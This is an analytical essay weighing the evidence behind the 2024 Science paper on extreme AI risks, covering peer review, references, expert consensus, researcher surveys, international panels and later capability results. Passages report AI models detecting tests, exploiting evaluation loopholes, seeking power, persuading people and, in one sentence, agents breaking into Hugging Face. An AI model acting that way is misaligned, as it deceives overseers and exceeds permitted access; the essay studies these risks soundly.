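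The comparison shows how useful such demands can be to an industry, but not that they are always wrong. Tobacco companies disputed studies of people who had already fallen ill, whereas a large-scale loss of control of AI has no victims to study. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about who holds the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If companies can withhold such information, a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time.

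Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including the registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each met only one, by creating a government AI institute.

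Process rules would also mean more paperwork for companies, and the information collected could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if stricter laws follow, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers. The first reply is weaker for small firms that have made no such promises, but most of them would be exempt if the rules applied only above a certain development cost.

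The two sides overlap more than the titles of their papers suggest. Krueger and Dawn Song both co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks. Song also joined Bommasani and Narayanan in a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy. Casper and colleagues criticize that article for vague goals and for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. Both sides want independent testing, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

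The disagreement is about stronger measures. The 2024 article called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues fear that such a standard will lead governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure, but they accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. That reason applies to the *Science* paper's proposals to restrict the autonomy of future systems or halt their development, but not to several of its other demands, such as incident reports and outside audits, which are process rules.

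## What peer review at Science did and did not test

Supporters of the 2024 paper can answer the charge of speculation partly by pointing out that *Science* published it. How much this helps depends on what the journal checked before publication.

### An article in which opinion is allowed

*Science* published the paper in its 24 May 2024 issue as a four-page Policy Forum. The journal's research articles report methods and results, which referees can examine. Policy Forums are commentary, and the editors decide case by case whether to consult outside experts. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts (2019), in *Engaging policy in science writing*, report that the publisher has told Policy Forum contributors that "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", and that these articles undergo outside review "in many cases".

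The label therefore doesn't settle whether anyone outside the journal reviewed this article. The University of Oxford's repository and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's catalog both list *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* as peer reviewed, but these entries come from two of the authors' universities, not from *Science*. The accepted manuscript, which the authors posted online, contains better evidence. A note at the end gives one author's affiliation (Ashwin Acharya's) "at the time of the first submission", which implies a later submission. Authors usually resubmit after referees have commented, although an editor can also ask for changes without consulting anyone. Outside review is therefore likely, but *Science* has not published any referee reports, so readers can't tell how many referees there were, what their fields were or what they objected to.

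"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" acknowledges some disagreement but doesn't present the sceptics' case. It says that there is "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, and that people disagree about how advanced AI will become. But the sentence about consensus assumes that extreme risks exist. Someone who knew the subject only from this article would not learn that some senior researchers consider extinction by AI very unlikely, or why. Four pages leave little room for that, but a sentence or two would have been enough.

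### How specific the advice was

Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 Policy Forums that *Science* published from 2011 to 2015 to measure how far each went in recommending policy. They checked whether the authors stated a specific position or proposal, who should act, and what those people should do. An article that met all three criteria counted as high in policy engagement. One with a specific proposal that was vague about the actors or the actions counted as medium, and one without a proposal counted as low. Slightly under 27% were high, almost 33% medium and just over 40% low. Detailed proposals are therefore acceptable in a Policy Forum, but most Policy Forums make none or leave them partly vague.

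The 2024 paper scores high or medium on this scale, depending on how strictly one applies the criterion about actors. It asks "major tech companies and public funders" to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and major AI companies to publish if-then commitments. Most of its other demands are addressed to "governments" or "regulators" and name no particular country or agency. Ruhl and colleagues gave only a medium score to an article on methane leaks from American natural gas systems, because it did not specify who should carry out its proposals. They gave a high score to an article that suggested what the World Health Organization should do about economic rewards for blood donors.

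The author list was also unusual for a Policy Forum. In the articles that Ruhl and colleagues studied, law and policy institutions accounted for 39% of author affiliations in the high group and 31% in the low group. By a rough count, only five of the 2024 paper's 25 authors gave such an affiliation. Two were at the RAND Corporation and one each at Princeton's school of public affairs, a governance institute at Tsinghua, and a Chinese university of political science and law. The count includes Kahneman, a psychologist, but not Hadfield, a legal scholar who listed other institutes. As a group, the authors knew more about how AI works than about how governments regulate, so any referees with a background in policy may have had the most to add.

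Ruhl and colleagues also found that the more specific an article's advice, the fewer citations it tended to receive. Articles with high engagement averaged a little over 100 citations, those with medium engagement about 200, and those with low engagement more than 250. The researchers suggest that scientists may find less to use in their own research in articles with specific advice. Their scale does not measure the quality of an article's evidence, so an article that makes a weak case can still score high.

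### What changed before publication

The reviews are secret, but readers can compare the November 2023 version of the preprint with the accepted manuscript. The title changed from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which narrowed the subject. The accepted manuscript also added a 25th author and the sentence admitting a lack of consensus, but it kept the description "short consensus paper".

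Two of the edits bear directly on the charge of speculation. According to the preprint, advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented control challenges. In the manuscript, AI "may soon pose" them. "May" is weaker than "will", but "soon" places the challenges in the near future, and a sceptic could find the new sentence harder to accept.

The other edit is a clearer improvement. The preprint said that "no one currently knows" how to align AI reliably with human values, which a reader can hardly check. The Science version instead gives two ways AI can end up with unintended goals, a flawed reward or gaps in the training data, and researchers can look for both in real systems. The passage cites a source only for the reward problem, although researchers had already published examples of the training-data problem and the preprint's own reference list includes two papers on it.

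The revision also added growth figures for chips and algorithms, and a passage on safety cases, which would require developers to make falsifiable claims. Together, these changes made the paper easier to test and more careful in tone.

Without the referee reports, nobody outside the process can tell who prompted a particular change. Referees often ask for changes of this kind, but the authors also had about half a year between the November preprint and publication. In that time they could have responded to readers of the preprint or to the editors, or changed their own minds.

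One of the additions suggests that the checking before publication had limits. The authors took their figure for training algorithms from a study by Erdil and Besiroglu, but did not mention that the study covered only image classification or that its estimate had a wide margin of error. Whoever checked the figure either missed the omission or accepted it as a reasonable simplification for a short article.

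*The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, 2025) cites studies showing that reviewers often miss major errors. Reviewers may not know the specific area, and those who do often lack the time or incentive to read thoroughly. The 2024 paper covers machine learning, computer security, weapons, regulation and the economics of computer chips, and few people could judge all of it well.

A referee could not have verified the conclusion about loss of control and extinction, even with unlimited time. A referee for a research article would probably have objected to a main conclusion with no references or probability, but authors may state such a conclusion as their opinion in a Policy Forum.

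### What the references support

The reference list of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* grew from 65 entries to 95, and it is a large part of what distinguishes the paper from the open letters. But the list helps answer the charge of speculation only if its references support the disputed claims. The table sorts the references by where each first appears.

| Part of the paper | References that first appear there |
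|---|---|
| Abstract | 1 |
| Rapid progress in AI | 16 |
| Risks to society | 23 |
| Research agenda | 27 |
| Policy proposals | 28 |

More than half of the listed sources therefore first appear in the sections on what to do about the risk. A well-sourced account of how other industries write safety cases gives little evidence to someone who doubts that the risk exists.

The passage on losing control begins with the claim that people may be unable to restrain a system with the wrong goals, and ends with the warning about extinction. It cites 11 of the paper's 95 references. Four support statements about existing software: computer worms spread and avoid detection, AI is improving at skills such as hacking and manipulation, and AI assistants help to write much of the world's code. The other seven are about what future systems, or the organizations using them, might do: four concern strategies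 a system could use to reach its goals, one concerns self-copying, and two concern the pressure on companies and governments to reduce human checking. The seven include the theorem on power-seeking and the trial in which simple agents completed only the easiest tasks. So the passage cites some evidence that the ingredients of a loss of control exist or could exist, but none that anyone has observed a loss of control.

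Many of the sources had not been peer reviewed when the preprint cited them. In the second half of its reference list, which is mostly about research problems and policy, 13 of the 31 entries are preprints and nine are conference papers or journal articles. The other nine include a page on OpenAI's website, a technical standard, a handbook chapter, a white paper, a database of AI incidents and a brief from the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had dismissed the extinction warning in 2023.

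Preprints are normal in machine learning, where researchers often read and build on a result long before a conference accepts it. Many are good. But a critic who complains that these warnings have bypassed normal science can point out that reviewing one four-page article doesn't mean reviewing everything it cites. Eight of the same 31 sources also share at least one author with the article. That is to be expected when leading specialists write about their own field, but it makes those eight citations weaker evidence that other people agree with them.

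### A paper that a chair called too speculative

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), one of the 13 preprints, sets out the case for dangerous AI in more detail than the *Science* paper could. It argues that developers could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Ngo posted the first version in August 2022, and people discussed drafts in public. Mindermann also co-wrote the *Science* paper.

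*What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* was a forum post that later became a paper, and forum readers went through it step by step. One objected to the claim that AGI would process information far faster than a brain, because larger models generally run more slowly than small ones. The reply was that the original wording was "probably misleading" and had been changed. Another reader, imagining how sceptical researchers would react, thought the sections on large-scale goals were the least well argued. This reader also noted that the argument against using some AGIs to supervise others, that they might collude, appeared only in a footnote. Anyone reading the forum exchange can match an objection to the change it caused, which nobody can do for the *Science* paper.

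In an April 2023 comment that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *From the comments, on AI safety*, Ngo (2023) agreed that researchers who worried about AI had been "remiss" in not writing more formal papers. Ngo knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. Ngo's own paper with Chan and Mindermann was then under review at a leading machine-learning conference, and its aim was to establish the danger as "a credible scientific hypothesis". This is more modest than proving that the danger is real, and referees can reasonably judge whether a hypothesis is credible.

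*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay from the newsletter The Violet Hour, reports that a conference chair vetoed a paper as "too speculative" even though the referees liked it. The account is secondhand and doesn't name the conference. If it is accurate, the charge of speculation made it harder for researchers to get their argument through peer review. It would be unfair for critics to complain that such arguments were missing from the reviewed literature if conferences rejected them for being about the future.

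The essay supports serious academic discussion of the topic but raises substantive objections. To threaten civilization, an AI system needs goals so broad that enormous power would help it achieve them. Ngo and colleagues suggested that such goals might emerge because human ambitions have grown far beyond anything in our ancestors' environment. The essay calls this suggestive but unconvincing, because humans are only one example. A person who wants to be a good father also wants some money and influence, but not unlimited amounts of either. The same objection applies to the *Science* paper, which explains why a system with an unintended goal might seek more resources, but not why it would seek enough to disempower humanity.

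The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* for 2024. A commenter on the original post wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a major machine-learning conference had accepted a general case for AI as an existential risk. The published abstract is more cautious than the post. The post said that, unless people act to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable to humans, while the abstract says that such systems "could learn" to deceive people and seek power. The abstract also calls the work a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems" and says it reviews "emerging evidence".

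Both papers appeared in respected venues as openly argumentative work, one as a position paper and the other as a Policy Forum. Their acceptance shows that editors and referees found the arguments worth publishing, not that anyone had verified the forecasts.

### What acceptance certifies

Some researchers claim more for peer review than this. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above 35%, largely because of an argument in one of its author's own papers. The post says that professional computer scientists had "certified" the argument as valid, and that they were obviously not just deferring to people already worried about AI. A commenter disagreed, writing that peer review certifies, as a first approximation, that the author "is not an obvious crank" and that someone in the field would find the argument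 interesting. The post's author offered to bet on a survey asking computer scientists whether they recommend only papers that seem valid to them.

The author might well have won that bet, since most reviewers probably try to recommend only valid work. But an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false or improbable. To reach 35%, the author had to assign a probability to each of the paper's assumptions. Those probabilities appeared in the post, not in the paper the referees approved.

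*An alignment journal coming soon* describes a planned journal on AI alignment that is meant to make clearer what its reviewers have approved. The journal would pay reviewers, credit them publicly and use language models to flag checkable errors. It would publish each accepted paper with a guide in which the reviewers explain who the paper is for, what it contributes and what caveats apply. A similar guide to the *Science* paper could have shown readers which steps the reviewers considered well supported and which they had accepted as opinion.

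### The effect of famous names

The *Science* paper had much better-known authors than most submitted manuscripts do. They included three Turing Award winners and Kahneman, who had won the Nobel prize in economics. Even if *Science* had removed their names before review, a referee could easily have recognized the work, because the preprint had been public since October 2023.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much such names can matter. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. At the time Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*, which summarizes the experiment. The team submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* and invited some 3,300 researchers to review it, with invitations that named only Smith, only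 Inoua or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's.

People who agree to review a laureate's work may be more favorable to it from the start. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues took the reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and randomly gave them one of the three versions, so that similar people judged the same text. Among those who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

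These differences grow when an editor consults more than one reviewer. If two reviewers decide independently, the chance that neither recommends rejection is about 59% with Smith's name (0.77²), 27% with no name (0.52²) and 12% with Inoua's (0.35²). A manuscript that would usually draw at least one recommendation to reject if it carried no name could get past both reviewers more often than not under a famous one.

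The experiment used one finance manuscript and compared a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown, who are about as far apart in reputation as two researchers can be, so the size of the effect at *Science* could be quite different. It does not show that the reviewers of the 2024 paper were lenient. Policy Forum editors also have a legitimate reason to care who the authors are, since part of the news was that these particular people agreed. But if the authors' names helped the paper through review, its acceptance is a less independent check on their judgment. A reader who trusts the paper because its authors are eminent, and trusts it more because it passed review, may be counting their eminence twice.

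## Whose consensus the papers represent

Most people who believe that HIV causes AIDS have never examined the evidence. They reasonably rely on the near-unanimous agreement of the scientists who have. The agreement behind the *Science* paper and the IDAIS statements is meant to carry weight in a similar way. But scientists can agree because they share a bias or a political aim, and then their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

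### When agreement is evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller advises people who cannot check a claim themselves to look for the best explanation of the experts' agreement. They can rely on the claim if the best explanation is that the experts know it to be true, but not if luck, a shared bias or a common interest would explain the agreement just as well.

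Miller's example of a common interest is *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a 1956 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. The leading geneticists who drafted it presented a united position, although they disagreed strongly about how much radiation was safe. They worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Both reasons would have applied even if the position was false.

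Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for an agreement that meets three conditions together. The parties must mean the same thing, which requires the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic categories. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. And the parties must be socially diverse. These conditions make it less likely, respectively, that the parties agree only on wording, that one faulty method has misled them all, or that they share a prejudice. All of this is a matter of degree, and a few dissenters do not prevent a consensus.

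Miller also holds that a group reaches a consensus when its members commit to letting a claim stand as the group's position and to defending it in public, even if some of them privately doubt it. This is a fair description of how 25 people come to sign one article.

An agreement that fails the test may still be correct. Miller's later article, *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, examined the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The courts had relied partly on a scientific consensus that the drug was safe. Miller concluded that this consensus did not come from knowledge and that the courts had no good reason to defer to it. This implies only that the courts needed to look at the evidence itself, not that Bendectin was harmful.

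### The *Science* authors and the IDAIS signatories

Most of the *Science* paper's authors are computer scientists. They share standards for judging whether an algorithm works, but no one has an agreed standard for judging whether people will lose control of systems that do not yet exist. The paper says only that people "may" lose control, so authors with very different estimates of that risk could all defend its conclusion without noticing how much they disagree.

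Working in two languages is a further problem for the IDAIS signatories. The English and Chinese texts of their London statement give different figures for the money and lives at stake, so some signatories may have agreed to different claims. They probably mean much the same thing by their more concrete demands, such as the demand that no AI system copy itself without permission.

The second condition requires independent lines of evidence for one conclusion. For example, geologists can date a rock by the decay of several different elements. Each method could go wrong in its own way, so matching dates are strong evidence. The *Science* paper cites experiments, a theorem and figures on spending and chips, but these mostly support different steps of the argument. The spending figures make it more likely that companies will build very capable systems, but they aren't evidence that such systems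 will have harmful goals.

The best-supported step is that training can produce goals nobody intended, because experiments and theory agree on it. The paper describes two routes to the final step, an irreversible loss of control. Machines could seek power, or organizations could hand over too many decisions. Having two arguments strengthens the conclusion, but neither route had been observed on that scale. The first IDAIS statement has no references, so its signatories may have drawn on different evidence or may all have read the same few papers.

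Both groups look strongest on social diversity. Their mix of countries helps guard against national bias, and the few *Science* authors from outside computer science help a little against the habits of a single discipline. Neither does much to address the more obvious worry that people who already fear AI are the ones who agree to write and sign such texts. None of the best-known critics of the 2023 letters, such as LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, signed the paper or an IDAIS statement.

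The signatories may also have hidden their disagreements, as the geneticists did in 1956. The *Science* signatories wanted new laws, so they had a motive to appear united. But their article admits to a lack of consensus, which the geneticists avoided doing. Without the drafts of the IDAIS statements, nobody outside the meetings can check whether those signatories hid anything.

By Miller's standard, the authors' agreement is reasonably good evidence for the early parts of their case, particularly the claim about unintended goals. It is much weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI. The paper's references also support that part least, and the number of people who agreed does not make up for this.

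### What other AI researchers think

Surveys can reach researchers who would have refused to sign such texts, if those people answer.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a small group of campaigners is worried. But the figure combines support for two very different policies, a somewhat slower pace and a halt. Someone could also favour a slower pace because of unemployment or fraud while thinking extinction far-fetched, so the result does not show that most of the researchers accept the *Science* paper's conclusion.

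Opinion may have changed quickly. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that four in ten surveyed researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. "Not as quickly as possible" is a milder position than "slower or not at all", yet a smaller share accepted it in 2025 than accepted the stronger position in 2026. Either researchers became much more worried in a year and a half, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Incidents in 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, make the first explanation plausible but don't rule out the second.

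The best-documented surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15% according to the AI Impacts *FAQ*. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one.

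A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error. Half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more, but they are only 7 or 8% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. If everyone who didn't answer thought the danger negligible, the typical researcher would think so too. AI Impacts gives several reasons to reject this extreme assumption. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants so that people without strong feelings would also have a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up.

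In the most persuasive check, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave a median of 5%. A higher response rate among researchers who were already alarmed therefore can't explain the result.

But the same finding also weakens the survey as evidence of danger. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as the whole group, the answer probably doesn't draw on much knowledge. They may have written 5% because it is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In Miller's terms, luck and habit would explain the agreement about as well as knowledge would. Grace thinks the figures disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are good enough for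 that purpose, but she does not offer them as reliable forecasts.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the AI Impacts survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts points out that it used four versions of the question about extinction and got similar answers to all of them. It also asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. The similar answers show that the exact wording made little difference, but they don't resolve Dietterich's complaint, because every version presented an extinction-like outcome that respondents might never have raised themselves.

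A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's account, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. AI Impacts, which runs rival surveys, notes that the response rate was only 4% and that the team apparently did not try to measure who had chosen not to respond.

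The two results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because one survey was about how likely a disaster is and the other was about which worry comes first. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. If both surveys are roughly right, most AI researchers don't dismiss the danger that the *Science* paper describes, though they worry more about other risks.

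Later work has not changed this picture much. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on AI Impacts' 2024 survey, summarizes the respondents' expectations in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 international experts described by MIT Sloan, found catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers before they reconsider. This gives them more time to think than a quarter-hour questionnaire does, but it also draws their answers together, so agreement in the last round is less impressive than the same agreement in the first.

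### Panels with a wider membership

Governments have tried to avoid the problem of self-selected authors by choosing the experts themselves. The largest such effort is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel. The nominators included China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and the United Nations. The published list does not include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, although many of the report's writers and advisers work at American universities.

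The panel has less power than its size suggests, because its members gave "technical feedback only" and a team of more than 30 writers under Bengio had full discretion over the text. Neither the panel members nor the report endorses any policy. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel then read a combined draft, as did a group of senior advisers and people from companies and civil society. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The British government's AI Security Institute and Bengio's own institute, Mila, supplied the secretariat.

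Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement by giving a range of possibilities. They write that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They do not say which experts expect which outcome or how many are on each side, and they do not describe any vote or any procedure by which a panel member could attach a signed objection. A disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including Bengio.

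That disclaimer matters because the contributors include several prominent sceptics. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers, alongside Hinton and Russell. This mixture, which none of the earlier documents had, gave people who reject extinction forecasts a chance to challenge the drafts. But nobody can cite Narayanan's name as support for anything in the report, since he did not sign it the way Hinton signed the *Science* paper.

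The result is more cautious than the *Science* paper. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe". They place loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The relevant evidence is that existing models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities before a model is released, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing, whatever they think about extinction.

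The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the new one leaves out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics who think present harms deserve more attention have some reason to object. The writers set discrimination aside before they began, so the space given to loss of control does not show that 30 governments' nominees consider it more important than discrimination. Bengio and colleagues say other bodies will cover such issues, and mention the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report in July 2026.

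*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in the same month. Singapore had brought together researchers, officials and company staff on 18 and 19 May. The document lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, who all took part as individuals. Seven people came from the Future of Life Institute, whose president sat on the steering committee.

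The contributors agreed on what researchers should study, which is easier than agreeing on how great the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand can still want better tests for that risk. Companies also have a commercial reason to support the agenda, since customers hesitate to buy AI agents they consider unreliable. This broad agreement therefore supports funding safety research far more than it supports the *Science* paper's forecast.

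The contributors write that abilities and behaviours that undermine human control are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and they call these early warnings of a loss of control. They add that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which may make the oversight hard for people to understand or check. They recommend research on tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and on ways to verify oversight delegated to AI systems. Staff from the companies concerned contributed to the text, so the claim about current practice is better evidence than a similar claim from outsiders would be.

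The contributors describe the document as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Yet its summary says that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. That is a mild policy judgment, but the fact that more than 100 people agreed on a list of research topics does not show that they all share it.

### The same people in several documents

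Fourteen people are listed as taking part in at least two of the *Science* paper, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, so the similar conclusions in these documents did not come from three fully separate groups of experts. The count covers the *Science* paper's 25 authors, the 60 people whom the 2026 report lists as its chair, writers and advisers, and everyone listed in the Singapore document.

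| Documents | People who took part |
|---|---|
| All three | Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| *Science* paper and Singapore Consensus | Tegan Maharaj, Dawn Song, Lan Xue |
| *Science* paper and International AI Safety Report | Geoffrey Hinton |
| International AI Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Stephen Clare, Malcolm Murray, Kwan Yee Ng |

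The count leaves out the report's reviewers, some of whom, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, later contributed in Singapore too. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang also convened IDAIS, so they took part in all four efforts. The overlap continued in October 2026, when a research program at Cambridge published a paper warning that AI that helps develop its own successors could compress a year of progress into five weeks. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) presented it as a joint warning by 22 leading scholars, including Hinton and Bengio.

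Only 10 of the 60 people on the International AI Safety Report's list appear in the Singapore document, but the overlap is greatest among the people with the most influence over the texts. Half of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper. Mindermann co-wrote that paper, advised Bengio on the 2026 report and was a lead writer of the Singapore document. Casper was also a lead writer of that document and had helped write the report. The Singapore document's contributors call it a complement to the International AI Safety Report, so it was not meant as a second opinion.

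There is a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people each estimate something, that their errors are of similar size, and that ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from this number of fully independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.2, the 25 *Science* authors would be equivalent to about 4.3 independent people. Singapore's steering committee adds seven people who had not written the *Science* paper, and the resulting 32 would be equivalent to about 4.4. If all 14 committee members had been newcomers, the total of 39 would be equivalent to about 4.5. The figure could never go above 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however many more people signed.

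Nobody has measured ρ for these groups, and 0.2 is only an illustration. Still, the calculation suggests that the repeated names matter less than they seem to. Replacing them all with new people would barely have helped if the new people had read the same papers, gone to the same meetings and accepted the same kind of invitation. A lower correlation would help, and that means agreement between people who have different reasons for their views and would normally expect to disagree.

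Song and Narayanan reached that kind of agreement in their 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy, but they agreed on how governments should learn about AI's risks, not on how large those risks are.

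## Which claims of the 2024 paper have since been tested

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in May 2024, made many claims about systems that nobody had built yet. Developers have since come much closer to building them, so researchers can now compare several of the claims with how AI systems behave.

### Ability beyond the human level

The claim that nothing fundamental stops AI at human level rested on examples of programs that each did only one thing, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI has since moved on to problems that professional mathematicians had long failed to solve. For example, OpenAI has announced progress on such problems in geometry, cryptography and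 complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

These results confirm that even general-purpose AI systems can surpass human ability. The 2024 paper also asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people "across many critical domains", which has only partly happened. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors during long tasks.

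### AI that speeds up AI research

The 2024 *Science* paper said that AI was already helping to develop better AI. OpenAI tried to measure this inside the company in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

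A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose researchers give half of their work to agents, which instantly complete 46% of that half. People still have to do 77% of the work, so research goes at most 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as fast, and checking the agents' work reduces the gain. Researchers seem to value the agents more highly than this. When asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

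Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping rival developers. Even people who could see this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

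Megan Kinniment led the 2023 tests in which agents managed only the easiest tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now report that these capabilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task AI can complete, measured in human working time, and compared the results with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's data implied.

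Naam's comparison is a serious objection to forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two. It is a weaker objection to the *Science* paper, which allowed that powerful general systems might not arrive until the 2030s. AI now does part of the work of AI research, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much this speeds up the field.

### Persuasion and criminal use

The 2024 paper listed "social manipulation" among the skills that AI was improving at. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content was sometimes as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Four months later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

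This confirms that AI can persuade people, but the researchers had given it that task. The *Science* paper warned about systems that use persuasion to protect their own goals, which is a claim about propensity as well as capability.

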